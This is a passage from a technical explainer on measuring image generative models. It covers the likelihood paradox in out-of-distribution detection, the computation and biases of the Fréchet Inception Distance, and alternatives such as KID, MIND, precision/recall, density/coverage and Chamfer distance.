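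A typicality test instead treats an NLL as suspicious if it is far from the usual value in either direction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up from the group that reported the house-number result, proposes such a test for batches of images. Serrà and colleagues also tried a simple version for single images, which measures the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. The table gives their AUROC values for a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

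| Unfamiliar images | NLL | Compressed size alone | Distance from average | NLL minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both corrections fix the worst failures. But the two-sided test does no better than guessing on faces, because their NLL is close to that of CIFAR-10 images. The batch version, for which Serrà and colleagues list results on pairs of images, reached an AUROC of only 0.420 on house numbers. The complexity correction does better, but its results depend on the compressor. For a flow trained on clothing, the correction's AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with one compression format and 0.493 with another.

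The correction is also weakest where the unfamiliar images most resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of other objects, some in categories close to those of CIFAR-10. With an autoregressive model in place of the flow, the corrected score separated the two datasets at 0.535, barely above chance. This matters for judging generators because their mistakes usually resemble the training data much more closely than house numbers resemble the objects in CIFAR-10.

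Later work has not resolved the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again finds that models trained on CIFAR-10 or on faces give house numbers a higher likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares flows of several sizes trained on faces and finds no strong link between a model's quality and its ability to spot CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of generator, can fail catastrophically at this task. Better generators are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

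Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, keeps the flow but alters the images before scoring them. The method compares each image with a stored bank of familiar ones and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This raises the NLL of unfamiliar images above that of familiar ones, restoring the expected order. The order remains correct even when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the original image, which suggests that the comparison with the stored images supplies most of the information and the likelihood mainly reflects how much noise the method added.

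In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still describes the paradox as a limit on likelihood-based detection. It proposes judging batches of images by the likelihoods at many points inside a model instead of the single final value. Other detectors use different quantities from the same models, such as local intrinsic dimension or the variance along the sampling path.

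### Likelihood and FID across real models

The constructed examples at the start showed that likelihood and visual quality don't always go together. In published diffusion models they often don't, if visual quality is measured by FID. Shen and colleagues trained two versions of their model with different amounts of starting noise. On CIFAR-10, the version with the better likelihood (2.50 bits per dimension against 2.78) had the worse FID (10.18 against 9.42). The pattern was the same on ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels. Shen and colleagues say that a slightly worse FID is common among models with better likelihoods, and they could not see a difference between the two sets of images.

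Models with nearly equal likelihoods can also have very different FIDs. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) lists four older models with 2.98 or 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and FIDs of 2.92, 6.35, 10.27 and 34.90.

The main experiment by Esfandiari and colleagues helps explain why. They combined two already trained diffusion models, EDM, which was tuned for image quality, and VDM, which was tuned for likelihood. EDM starts from pure noise and forms the overall picture, then VDM takes over for the remaining, less noisy steps. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as VDM's share of the noise range grows.

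| Share of the range given to VDM | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 0.7 | 2.63 | 6.86 |
| All (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 |

In the first three rows, the NLL falls by 0.58 bits per dimension, nearly 1,800 bits per image, while FID hardly changes. From the third row down, the NLL stays almost constant while FID becomes more than four times worse. The likelihood depends mostly on the last steps, where the remaining noise is almost invisible, while FID depends mostly on the earlier steps that determine the shapes.

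Invisible detail can weigh heavily in the likelihood because even faint noise takes many bits to encode. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ grey levels has an entropy of about $\log_2(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e})$ bits per colour value. For $\sigma = 2$, which is hard to see, this is 3.05 bits, more than the best models use per colour value to encode CIFAR-10 images.

The merged model in the third row matches or beats both of the models it combines on both scores, so the trade-off does not always hold. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports a likelihood-based training objective that improved both FID and NLL. Still, the evidence rules out predicting one score from the other. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the score-matching loss, the training objective of diffusion models, which is closely linked mathematically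 to likelihood. Changes in the loss did not reliably predict changes in FID, either during training or when the researchers added noise to the network's predictions.

### Blur, noise and a sixth finger

A blurrier picture usually gets a better (lower) NLL than a sharper one. An unusually low NLL can therefore be a warning sign of blur, but a sharp photograph of a clear sky may have one too.

Noise raises the NLL, as it should in a measure where higher means worse. By the entropy formula above, doubling the amplitude of strong, independent noise adds about one bit per dimension. But gravel, grass and hair also take many bits to encode, so a high NLL on a single image may reflect either a grainy rendering or a detailed subject.

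False content is even harder to detect, because it may hardly change the NLL. Suppose that a perfect model gives a six-fingered hand a millionth of the probability of the same hand with five fingers. The extra finger then adds $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits, to the NLL. That is 0.006 bits per dimension in a CIFAR-10-sized image and 0.0001 in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Jagwani and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.58 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 images, which is nearly 1,800 bits per image, so ordinary differences in texture would far outweigh the finger's 20 bits.

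Some false content may even raise an image's likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues cite an earlier finding that inserting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow model. Smoothing away a small lesion in a generated medical image could plausibly have the same effect. The 20 bits for the extra finger would be easiest to detect by comparing two images that differ only in the finger, but an evaluator with a single generated image can't make that comparison.

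## How does the Fréchet Inception Distance turn two sets of images into one number?

FID reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of its Inception-v3 features, and measures how far apart the two summaries are.

### From the Inception Score to FID

FID's predecessor, the Inception Score, uses the network's class predictions instead of its features. For each generated image $x$, Inception-v3 outputs a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet. The score is

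$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\big]\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the average prediction over all the generated images. The score is high when the network is confident about each image but its predictions vary from one image to the next. It ranges from 1, when every image gets the same prediction, to the number of classes.

The Inception Score is calculated without real images, so a generator that had learned one clear picture per class could get the maximum score. The score can also be meaningless for subjects outside ImageNet's classes. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) found that real photographs of bedrooms scored 2.36, while images from a GAN with a very poor FID of 293 scored 2.40.

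Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to bring real images into the comparison. They started from the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials are one such family, and their averages are the moments of a distribution. Heusel and colleagues used moments of Inception features instead of pixels and, for practical reasons, kept only the mean and covariance. They treated each set of features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Two sets of images with the same feature mean and covariance therefore have an FID of zero, even if their features differ in other ways.

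Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the distance itself back to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who was developing Paul Lévy's proposal for comparing two probability distributions. The distance is now better known as the Wasserstein-2 distance.

### The calculation

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size on which Inception-v3 was trained.
2. Run each image through the network and record the 2,048 outputs of its last pooling layer, just before it predicts a class.
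3. For each set of images, compute the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.
4. Combine the results for the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Heusel and colleagues used all the training images for the real set and 50,000 images for the generated set.

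If each Gaussian were a heap of sand, the FID would be the lowest possible average squared distance that the grains travel when one heap is reshaped into the other. It is therefore the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians.

The first term is the squared distance that one distribution must move for its mean to match the other's. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ are the total variances of the two sets. The last part subtracts the variation the sets share. If the covariances are equal, $(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}$ is $\Sigma_r$, and the trace term is zero.

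With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose three real images have the feature values 1, 3 and 5, and three generated images have 4, 5 and 6. The means are 3 and 5. The sample variances, which divide by $n-1 = 2$, are 4 and 1, so the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The FID is $(3-5)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 5$. Four of the five units come from the shift in the mean and one from the generated images' lack of variety.

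With more features, the FID also depends on their covariance. For example, two features might have the same means and a variance of 1 in both sets. If their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and zero in the generated ones, the FID is 0.42, although each feature on its own matches perfectly.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on photographs of celebrities by adding noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, or by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different split of the data, and the Inception Score performed better. So this advantage of FID may depend on the details of the test.

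### Resizing and compression

A program that shrinks an image should first average neighbouring pixels, using a wider area the more it shrinks the image. Otherwise, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged false patterns, called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common FID programs for the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow averaged over the same width however much they shrank the image.

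To measure the effect, they shrank a set of real face photographs from 1,024 pixels to 299 with the image library PIL, which adjusts the filter width correctly. They then compared this reference set with the same photographs shrunk by other methods and with faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN.

| Resizing method for the compared images | FID of the same real faces | FID of StyleGAN2 faces |
|---|---|---|
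| PIL, bicubic (as for the reference) | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Keeping the nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Every value in the middle column should be zero. Recent methods usually differed by less than 1 on this dataset, so a mismatch in software could easily outweigh a real difference between generators. This mismatch can arise when one group compares its images with feature statistics that another group published for a real dataset.

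Resizing both sets of images with the same poor method hides most of the error but doesn't make FID a better measure. When both sets were resized with PyTorch, StyleGAN2's FID fell from 2.98 to 2.75. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that correct resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between the sets.

Compression has an even larger effect. Saving real faces of 256 by 256 pixels as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, even though the two versions look the same. StyleGAN2's synthetic faces got a much better score of about 3.

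Compression can also improve the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEG files. Its output had an FID of 4.00, which fell to 3.48 when they saved the generated images as JPEGs. The generator had learned what churches look like but had not fully reproduced the traces of JPEG compression. To make results comparable, they released clean-fid, a program that fixes the resizing method and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets.

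### Too few images

An FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average. The mean of a sample differs slightly from the true mean, and squaring turns errors in either direction into a positive distance. Two random samples from the same collection will therefore almost always have an FID above zero.

Bińkowski and colleagues work out the expected error exactly for a single Gaussian feature. If the real distribution is fully known and the generated set has $m$ images, their formula gives an excess of about

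$$\frac{\sigma_g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_g\sigma_r}{m}$$

when $m$ is large. The excess shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, but it is larger for a generator whose output varies more. They construct a case in which a generator with slightly too little variety gets a better expected score than a perfect one.

With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and the errors add up. Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test images, which are all real photographs of the same kinds of object. Even with 10,000 images, the FID was about 8.1.

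Evaluators often try to deal with this by using the same number of images for every generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show why that is not enough. For $N$ generated images,

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

and $K$ differs between generators. They trained two GANs with identical architectures and found that one had the better FID at some values of $N$ and the other at other values. (The Inception Score has a similar bias, but downwards.)

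Repeating the measurement does not reveal its bias, because the results barely vary. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, Chong and Forsyth found standard deviations of only 0.04 to 0.06. Bińkowski and colleagues show that the bias can reverse a ranking. In their simulation with 2,048-dimensional features, the true distances of two models were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the worse model had the lower estimate in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the better model had the lower estimate every time.

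Chong and Forsyth recommend computing the FID at several sample sizes $N$, plotting it against $1/N$ and extending the line to $1/N = 0$. Using 50,000 images, they accurately predicted the FID for 100,000. Some bias will always remain, since Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. They mix two distributions in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ images is then a polynomial in $\alpha$, but the FID is not, because it contains a standard deviation, which is the square root of a quadratic in $\alpha$.

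With 2,048 images or fewer, the covariance matrix is also rank-deficient, as Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIND*. A sample of $n$ images can vary around its mean in at most $n-1$ directions. For 1,000 images, the matrix therefore shows no variation in at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions, however varied the generator's output could be. A small reference set has the same defect, and generating more synthetic images does not fix it, which is a serious limit for a hospital with only a few hundred scans.

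### Real photographs in place of generated ones

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (November 2026) measured the sampling error on a standard benchmark. They drew random photographs from the ImageNet training set and scored them as if a generator had made them, using the full training set of 1.2 million images as the reference. The last column below is the product of their two figures.

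| Photographs in the "generated" set | FID | FID × number of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The FID falls by almost four-fifths even though the photographs in every row are equally real. The product in the last column is nearly constant, as Chong and Forsyth's formula predicts when the true distance is zero, so almost all of each score is sampling bias.

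A flawless ImageNet generator would therefore score about 0.85 with 50,000 images and, by the same rule, about 0.42 with 100,000. Vashist and colleagues used 100,000 images per model in their benchmark, where the GAN StyleGAN-XL scored 2.09 and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 scored 1.92. The gap of 0.17 is smaller than the likely bias in either score, and the bias may differ between the two, so these scores are not enough to rank the models. DiT-XL/2 did much better on another measure, the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one in a different network's feature space, scoring 58.00 against StyleGAN-XL's 76.17 (lower is better).

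Vashist and colleagues also argue that a low FID is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned the full distribution, because less than 1% of the training set was enough for an FID of 4.13. A program that had memorised 50,000 random training photographs and could produce nothing else would have an FID of 0.85, even though it lacked about 96% of the training set.

That is a good argument against treating a low FID as proof of coverage, but the test provides little evidence about whether FID detects missing kinds of image, because a random sample of 10,000 still has about ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Measuring how FID responds to a missing class would require removing one from the sample.

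### KID and MIND

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a way round the bias. It uses the same features as FID but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with feature lists $x$ and $y$ is

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3, \qquad d = 2{,}048.$$

For generated images $x_i$ and real images $y_j$,

$$\mathrm{KID} = \operatorname*{avg}_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \operatorname*{avg}_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - 2\operatorname*{avg}_{i,\,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

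If the two sets come from the same distribution, a generated image is on average as similar to a real image as to another generated one, and the terms cancel. The formula never compares an image with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased, and a single estimate can be negative. Because of the cube, KID reflects a distribution's skewness, or lopsidedness, as well as its mean and covariance.

The KID between CIFAR-10's training and test images was essentially zero with 2,000 images. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Bińkowski and colleagues advise averaging over small batches. They used 100 batches of 1,000 images in their experiments.

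KID is unbiased but has relatively high variance, which Chong and Forsyth suggest is why few researchers adopted it. It is also as sensitive as FID to careless resizing. In Parmar and colleagues' experiment with faces, real photographs shrunk with PyTorch had a KID of 0.0043, more than eight times that of correctly resized StyleGAN2 faces.

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which Berthet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2026, avoids estimating a covariance matrix. It starts by choosing a random direction in feature space and recording how far each image lies along it. This gives one list of numbers for the generated images and one for the real images. The program sorts both lists, pairs the smallest value with the smallest and so on upwards, and averages the squared differences. For the feature values in the hand-worked example, the pairs are 1 and 4, 3 and 5, and 5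 and 6. Their squared differences are 9, 4 and 1, with an average of 4.67. (The FID was 5 only because the sample variances divided by $n-1$ instead of $n$.)

The full score averages this result over $M$ random directions $u_i$:

$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\mathsf T}X)_j - \mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\mathsf T}Y)_j\Big)^2,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the features of $n$ generated and $n$ real images. Between 100 and 1,000 directions are enough. The factor $3d$, about 6,000, has no deeper meaning: Berthet and colleagues chose it to bring the values into the range familiar from FID.

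In tests with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, MIND reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND with 5,000 images also closely followed FID with 50,000, especially in the later stages. Once the features were available, MIND was over 100 times faster to compute than FID.

The gain over kernel methods is smaller. Berthet and colleagues also tested a relative of KID that uses a different similarity function, and it ranked training checkpoints and degrees of image damage about as reliably as MIND did. MIND's advantage was mainly in speed and memory. MIND also has sampling bias. It averages squared differences, which cannot be negative, so two separate samples of real photographs will still score above zero. Evaluators should therefore compare MIND values only at the same sample size.

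## Which faults does FID miss because it compares only averages and spreads?

Even without sampling bias, FID could be zero for two sets of images that look nothing alike, because it compares only the mean and covariance of their features.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

A feature might follow a bell curve across the real images, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a generator produces only images where that feature is −1 or +1, in equal numbers, the feature's mean and standard deviation are still 0 and 1, so the FID computed on it is zero. Yet the generator never produces an image with a value near 0, where real images are most common.

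Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that with any number of features, a distribution that differs from the real one can still have an FID of zero. If the real features do not follow a Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is such a distribution. If they do follow a Gaussian, a generator also gets zero if its features lie one standard deviation above or below the mean along each principal direction, independently and with equal probability, as in the example above.

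Berthet and colleagues give a recipe that needs surprisingly few points. Let the real features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, with variance $\lambda_i$ along the principal direction $u_i$. Put two points on each direction, at

$$\mu \pm \sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}\;u_i, \quad \text{each with probability } \frac{\lambda_i}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}.$$

The two points in each pair average to $\mu$, so the overall mean is $\mu$. The variance along $u_i$ is the total probability of its pair, $\lambda_i/\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$, times the squared distance $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$, which gives $\lambda_i$. With 2,048 features, 4,096 points are therefore enough for an FID of zero.

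These constructions are lists of features that no image may actually produce. Chen therefore tried the idea on pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. An optimiser adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7. A separate set of 512 real photographs scored worse, at 58.6. KID was close to zero for both.

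The photographs score so badly because 512 images are far too few for 2,048 features. Two such samples vary in different directions, and FID counts the variation they do not share as a difference between the sets.

The small reference sample also gave the noise an unfair advantage. The optimiser fitted the noise to the same sample that Chen used for scoring, including its accidental features, which a fresh set of photographs cannot match. The experiment therefore shows that someone can optimise noise to get a good FID, but not that noise generally gets a better FID than photographs.

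Another of Chen's experiments avoids this problem. Chen built a distribution of features with two clusters, matched its mean and covariance to those of CIFAR-10 photographs, and drew samples from it. With 2,000 samples, the FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for real photographs. With 25,000, it was 2.00, compared with 1.99. More data reduced the sampling bias, but the FID still did not distinguish the two distributions.

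An ordinary generator is unlikely to match both the mean and the covariance of real images' features by accident while producing very poor images. But *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that Inception features of standard datasets fail tests for a Gaussian distribution, so smaller differences that the mean and covariance don't capture may be common. FID is more likely to miss faults if a developer also uses it as a training objective.

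### How FID dilutes rare faults

A generator may produce mostly good images and a few that are badly broken. The following illustration uses one invented feature rather than measurements. Real images have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the generated ones, except that a fraction $e$ of them are displaced by 5. This moves the mean by $5e$ and raises the variance to $1 + 25e(1-e)$. The distance is therefore

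$$\mathrm{FID} = 25e^2 + \left(\sqrt{1 + 25e(1-e)} - 1\right)^2.$$

The table compares this with the average of a per-image score that is 5 points worse for each faulty image.

| Share of faulty images | FID | Change in the average per-image score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00018 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.5 |

Raising the share of faulty images, $e$, from 1% to 10% multiplies the FID by 55, but the change in the average per-image score becomes only ten times as large. When faults are rare, the shift in the mean and the change in the standard deviation are both roughly proportional to $e$, and FID squares them. A tenth as many faults therefore adds about a hundredth as much to the FID.

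Taking the square root of FID would make the numbers look more proportional, but it would not change how FID ranks generators. In this example, a generator with 1% of its images badly broken gets the same FID as one that shifts every image by 0.13 standard deviations, which a user might not notice.

FID is even less sensitive to varied faults. Suppose the 1% of broken images is split equally among ten faults, each displacing images along a different feature. The FID then falls from 0.016 to about 0.0018, although just as many images are broken. An average per-image score would still change by 0.05, and an evaluator could look at the worst images.

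### Opposite faults with the same score

FID does respond when a generator leaves out whole kinds of image. In another version of their test, Vashist and colleagues drew 50,000 real photographs from fewer and fewer ImageNet classes. The FID rose from 0.76 with all 1,000 classes to 7.80 with 500 and 35.46 with 100. But a generator that covers every class with poor images could also cause a rise like this.

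FID can't distinguish too little variety from too many extreme images because it is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the real and generated sets leaves the score unchanged. If a single feature has the same mean in both sets and a standard deviation of 1 in the real set, a generator with a standard deviation of 0.8 has too little variety and one with 1.2 produces too many extreme images, but both have an FID of 0.04.

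Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, showed that image sets with different faults can have similar FIDs. Their reference set contained CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes. A set with only four of those classes had a similar FID to a set with all five plus a sixth that did not belong. Two GANs trained on celebrity faces also had similar FIDs, 65 and 62. One made reasonable faces but too many dark pictures, while the other made more varied pictures with more artefacts.

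In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) compared several versions of the face generator StyleGAN. Two had almost the same FID, but one produced high-quality faces with less variety, while nearly all the other's faces were broken. The researchers could not think of an application that would favour the second.

### Precision and recall

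Sajjadi and colleagues proposed replacing the single number with two. They split the real distribution $r$ and the generated distribution $q$ into a shared part $s$ and two remainders:

$$r = \beta s + (1-\beta)\,\nu_r, \qquad q = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_q.$$

The precision $\alpha$ is the share of the generator's output that belongs to the shared part, and the recall $\beta$ is the share of the real distribution that does. Several choices of $s$ are usually possible, so the attainable pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ form a curve. Sajjadi and colleagues estimate this curve by sorting the features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and comparing how many of each every cluster contains.

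This approach failed on StyleGAN. It rated the version whose images were nearly all broken as essentially perfect and gave the lowest precision to a version with excellent but very similar faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the similar faces filled clusters containing no real images.

Their own version of precision and recall is now the usual one. It draws a sphere around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach that image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. Precision dropped sharply for the StyleGAN version with broken faces, and recall was low for the one with little variety.

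FID also missed a loss of variety in BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. Its pictures of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs but very low recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that real images in these classes vary little, so losing much of that variety adds little to the FID.

However, no fixed precision value counts as "good", because precision depends heavily on $k$. For one generator tested by Vashist and colleagues, precision was 0.52 with $k = 1$, 0.78 with $k = 3$ and 0.95 with $k = 10$. Real photographs compared with other real photographs had a precision of only 0.51 with $k = 1$, so a score that low does not mean that half of the images are unrealistic.

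### Density and coverage

An unusual real image can distort precision. Its nearest neighbours are far away, so its sphere is very large and may take in many poor generated images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, address this with density, which counts how many spheres contain each generated image instead of asking whether any does. For $M$ generated images $y_j$ and real images $x_i$ with spheres $B_i$,

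$$\mathrm{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i : y_j \in B_i\}.$$

With density, one large sphere adds only $1/k$ to an image's score. In the paper's worked example, where most of the generated images gather around a real outlier, precision is 100% and density is 60%. Coverage, the matching diversity score, is the share of real images whose spheres contain at least one generated image. It draws spheres only around real images because generated images tend to include more outliers.

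Unlike precision and recall, density and coverage have known expected values when the real and generated distributions are identical, which gives evaluators a baseline. Density should be 1, and coverage should be about $1 - 2^{-k}$ for large sets of equal size, or 0.969 when $k = 5$.

But density can exceed 1, and a higher value is not necessarily better. Chen restricted a version of StyleGAN2 to increasingly typical faces and compared them with its unrestricted output. Density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Density is also an average over the generated images, so high scores can offset low ones. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with three generated images. Two score 1.5 and the third scores 0 because it is far from every real image, yet the density is exactly 1, an ideal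 result.

Salvy and colleagues cap each image's contribution at 1, which lowers the result to 2/3. They also limit the size of the spheres and rescale the score so it falls in proportion to the share of bad images. A set with 1% bad images should score about 0.99, and one with 10% about 0.90. Unlike FID, the score doesn't square the effect of rare faults, as long as the bad images lie outside the spheres. A broken image whose features are close to those of real images still counts as good.

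Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores on artificial distributions for which they knew how a good score should behave. Every score failed many of the tests. None of the twelve passed a test in which the distributions were completely different in one dimension and identical in many others. The researchers explain that ordinary distance adds up differences over all dimensions, so the matching dimensions hide the one that differs.

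They conclude that none of these scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, although an imperfect score may still be useful for comparing generators. Their tests use data much simpler than real image features, but the failures still count against the scores. Salvy and colleagues report that their newer scores do well on the same tests. More recent proposals include *CADMA* (2026), which also starts from FID's inability to separate fidelity from diversity.

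### Two pentagons and Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues built a small example on which nearly all of the scores above fail. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated set shares no points with the real set. It consists of the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt{5}/2$, about 1.12.

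The two sets have the same mean and sample covariance, so the Fréchet distance is zero. With $k = 1$, the sphere around each real corner has a radius of 1.18, the distance to the next corner. The central point lies inside all five spheres, and each outer point lies inside two. Precision, recall and coverage are therefore all 1.00, and density is 15/6 = 2.50. Limiting each point's contribution, as Salvy and colleagues do, would reduce the density to 1.00, which is still a perfect score.

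The alternative that Vashist and colleagues propose, Chamfer distance, uses no spheres. Researchers already used the same measure to compare three-dimensional shapes. For $M$ generated images $y_j$ and $N$ real images $x_i$, both represented by their features,

$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i \lVert y_j - x_i\rVert, \qquad \text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert.$$

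Lower values are better for both fidelity and coverage. In the pentagon example, each outer point is 0.66 from the nearest real corner and the centre is 1 away, which gives a fidelity of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.66. Two separate samples of real photographs also have a Chamfer distance above zero, about 10.6 in the ImageNet test by Vashist and colleagues. They take the non-zero values in the pentagon example as a sign that the distributions differ, but those values are not enough on their own to show this. The score needs a real-against-real baseline just as much as FID does.

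Vashist and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. They compressed each photograph with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, added noise to the compressed code and decoded the result. They used the original photographs as the reference set and DINOv2 for the features. The first two rows of the table show this test at the weakest and strongest noise levels. The other two rows show the test repeated with ImageNet photographs and Inception features.

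| Photographs and noise level | Precision | Density | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 31.38 |
| LAION, 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet, 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 8.79 |
| ImageNet, 0.225 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 10.57 |

Precision stayed at 1.00 on the LAION photographs despite visible damage, because each damaged image remained inside a sphere, most obviously the one around its own original. This made the test unusually easy to pass, since a real generator's output has no original in the reference set. On ImageNet, the sphere-based density score fell by 18% while Chamfer-Fidelity rose by 20%, which suggests that the two were about equally sensitive there.

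Chamfer distance has its clearest advantage when some kinds of image become rare without disappearing. In a set of real photographs, Vashist and colleagues gradually increased the share belonging to 100 ImageNet classes from 10% to 90%. Recall improved slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, while Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 11.14. FID also worsened, from 0.76 to 26.64, but it could not show that the problem was a lack of diversity.

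Chamfer-Coverage also depends on the number of generated images. It improved from 10.57 to 9.56 when the set of real photographs standing in for generated images grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this correct behaviour because a denser sample leaves fewer gaps. However, producing more images can by itself improve a generator's score, so comparisons should use equal numbers of images.

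### A test with a sign

Chen's proposal, ZID, tests whether the real and generated images could have come from the same distribution and, if not, whether the generated images vary too little or too much. It first pools the two sets and measures the similarity between every pair of images. $U_r$ is the total similarity among the real images, and $U_g$ is the total among the generated ones. For sets of equal size, ZID uses the sum $U_r + U_g$ and the difference $U_r - U_g$.

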